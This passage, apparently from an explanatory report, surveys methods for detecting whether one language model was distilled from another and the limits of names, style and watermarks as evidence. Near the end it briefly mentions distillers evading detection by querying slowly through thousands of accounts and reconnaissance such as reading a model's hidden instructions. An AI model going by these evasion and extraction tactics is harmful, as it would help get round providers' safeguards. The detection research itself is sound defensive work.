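Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried to work out which model, called the teacher, had supplied a student's training text when the text had no watermark. They compare the student with an earlier version of itself:

score for a teacher = earlier version's loss on the teacher's text − student's loss on it

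A high score means the student's writing has become more like that teacher's. In tests on 19 students with four possible teachers, the scores always identified the right one. They also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven publicly released models that the researchers knew had learned from it.

Choosing the most likely teacher is easier than showing that distillation took place, because one candidate always scores highest. The researchers therefore required the top candidate to lead the second by a minimum margin. They then removed the true teacher from the list. When they had set the margin using other students of that teacher, the test never wrongly identified another model as the teacher. When they had set it using only other teachers, the test did so in 5 of 19 cases. In a real investigation, the teacher may well be one that was not used to set the margin.

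The method also needs token probabilities and the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, they identified none of the seven students. A company that hides its model's reasoning could still run the test itself, but outsiders would need that reasoning to check the result.

The method ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among possible teachers of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The release dates are consistent with that ranking, but Rawat and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration, partly because the possible teachers may have learned from each other.

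Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train one group of comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and another on independent answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles more. They detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2%, but tested only one teacher. At that level, an owner who tested 100 innocent models would accuse about two.

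### Borrowed names and familiar style

A chatbot's output sometimes names another company as its maker, or has a style that users associate with another model. This is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains many conversations copied from chatbots, and a developer who collects web pages will collect some of them. Sander and colleagues also note that crowd workers have used ChatGPT to do their tasks, so a developer who pays for human writing may receive a model's text.

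Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a developer distilled a rival's model. If 60% of distilled models sometimes output the rival's name as their own, but 30% of other models do too, seeing that name would raise the chance only to about 18%. Its absence would also be weak evidence, because a developer can easily train a model to output the right name.

Similarity of style can point to the wrong model. Rawat and colleagues tested a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. It identified the right teacher for every student of a Llama model but for none of the students of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that an earlier classifier based on grammatical patterns has no built-in way to answer "none of these", so it will pick one of the candidate models even when none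 of them was the teacher.

A more specific habit is better evidence, but it can still mislead. OpenAI's o1 model uses unusual characters more often than most models, and Rawat and colleagues found signs of this habit in all four student models they had trained on its text. They also tested nine models they had no reason to think had learned from o1, and three showed weaker but statistically significant signs. The researchers recommend treating the habit as a cue, not as evidence on its own.

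### What an owner can do with the proof

Even a one-in-a-million result shows only that a developer trained a model on certain text, not how the developer got it. A developer might buy transcripts from data vendors, as SenseTime reportedly did, or unknowingly collect watermarked answers from public web pages. To show that a company broke the rules, an owner would also need evidence such as account records or payments.

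Account records that link a company to the queries, combined with a watermark that links the answers to its product, could be hard to dispute. A court could also ask an independent expert to repeat a canary or watermark test, whereas outsiders have had to trust AI companies' claims about most of their account evidence.

The possibility of being caught later could also deter patient attackers. Sending queries slowly through thousands of accounts helps a distiller avoid detection at the time, but it doesn't remove a watermark from the answers. Proof deters only if it leads to a penalty the distiller cares about, and Anthropic's public accusation apparently didn't stop Moonshot.

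By the time an owner can test a copy, the distiller has already trained it and may have been selling it for months. If the distiller uses the copy only internally, the owner may never get to test it. These methods also can't reveal reconnaissance that produces no copy, such as scanning a company's servers, reading its model's hidden instructions or checking whether one patient's file is in a database.
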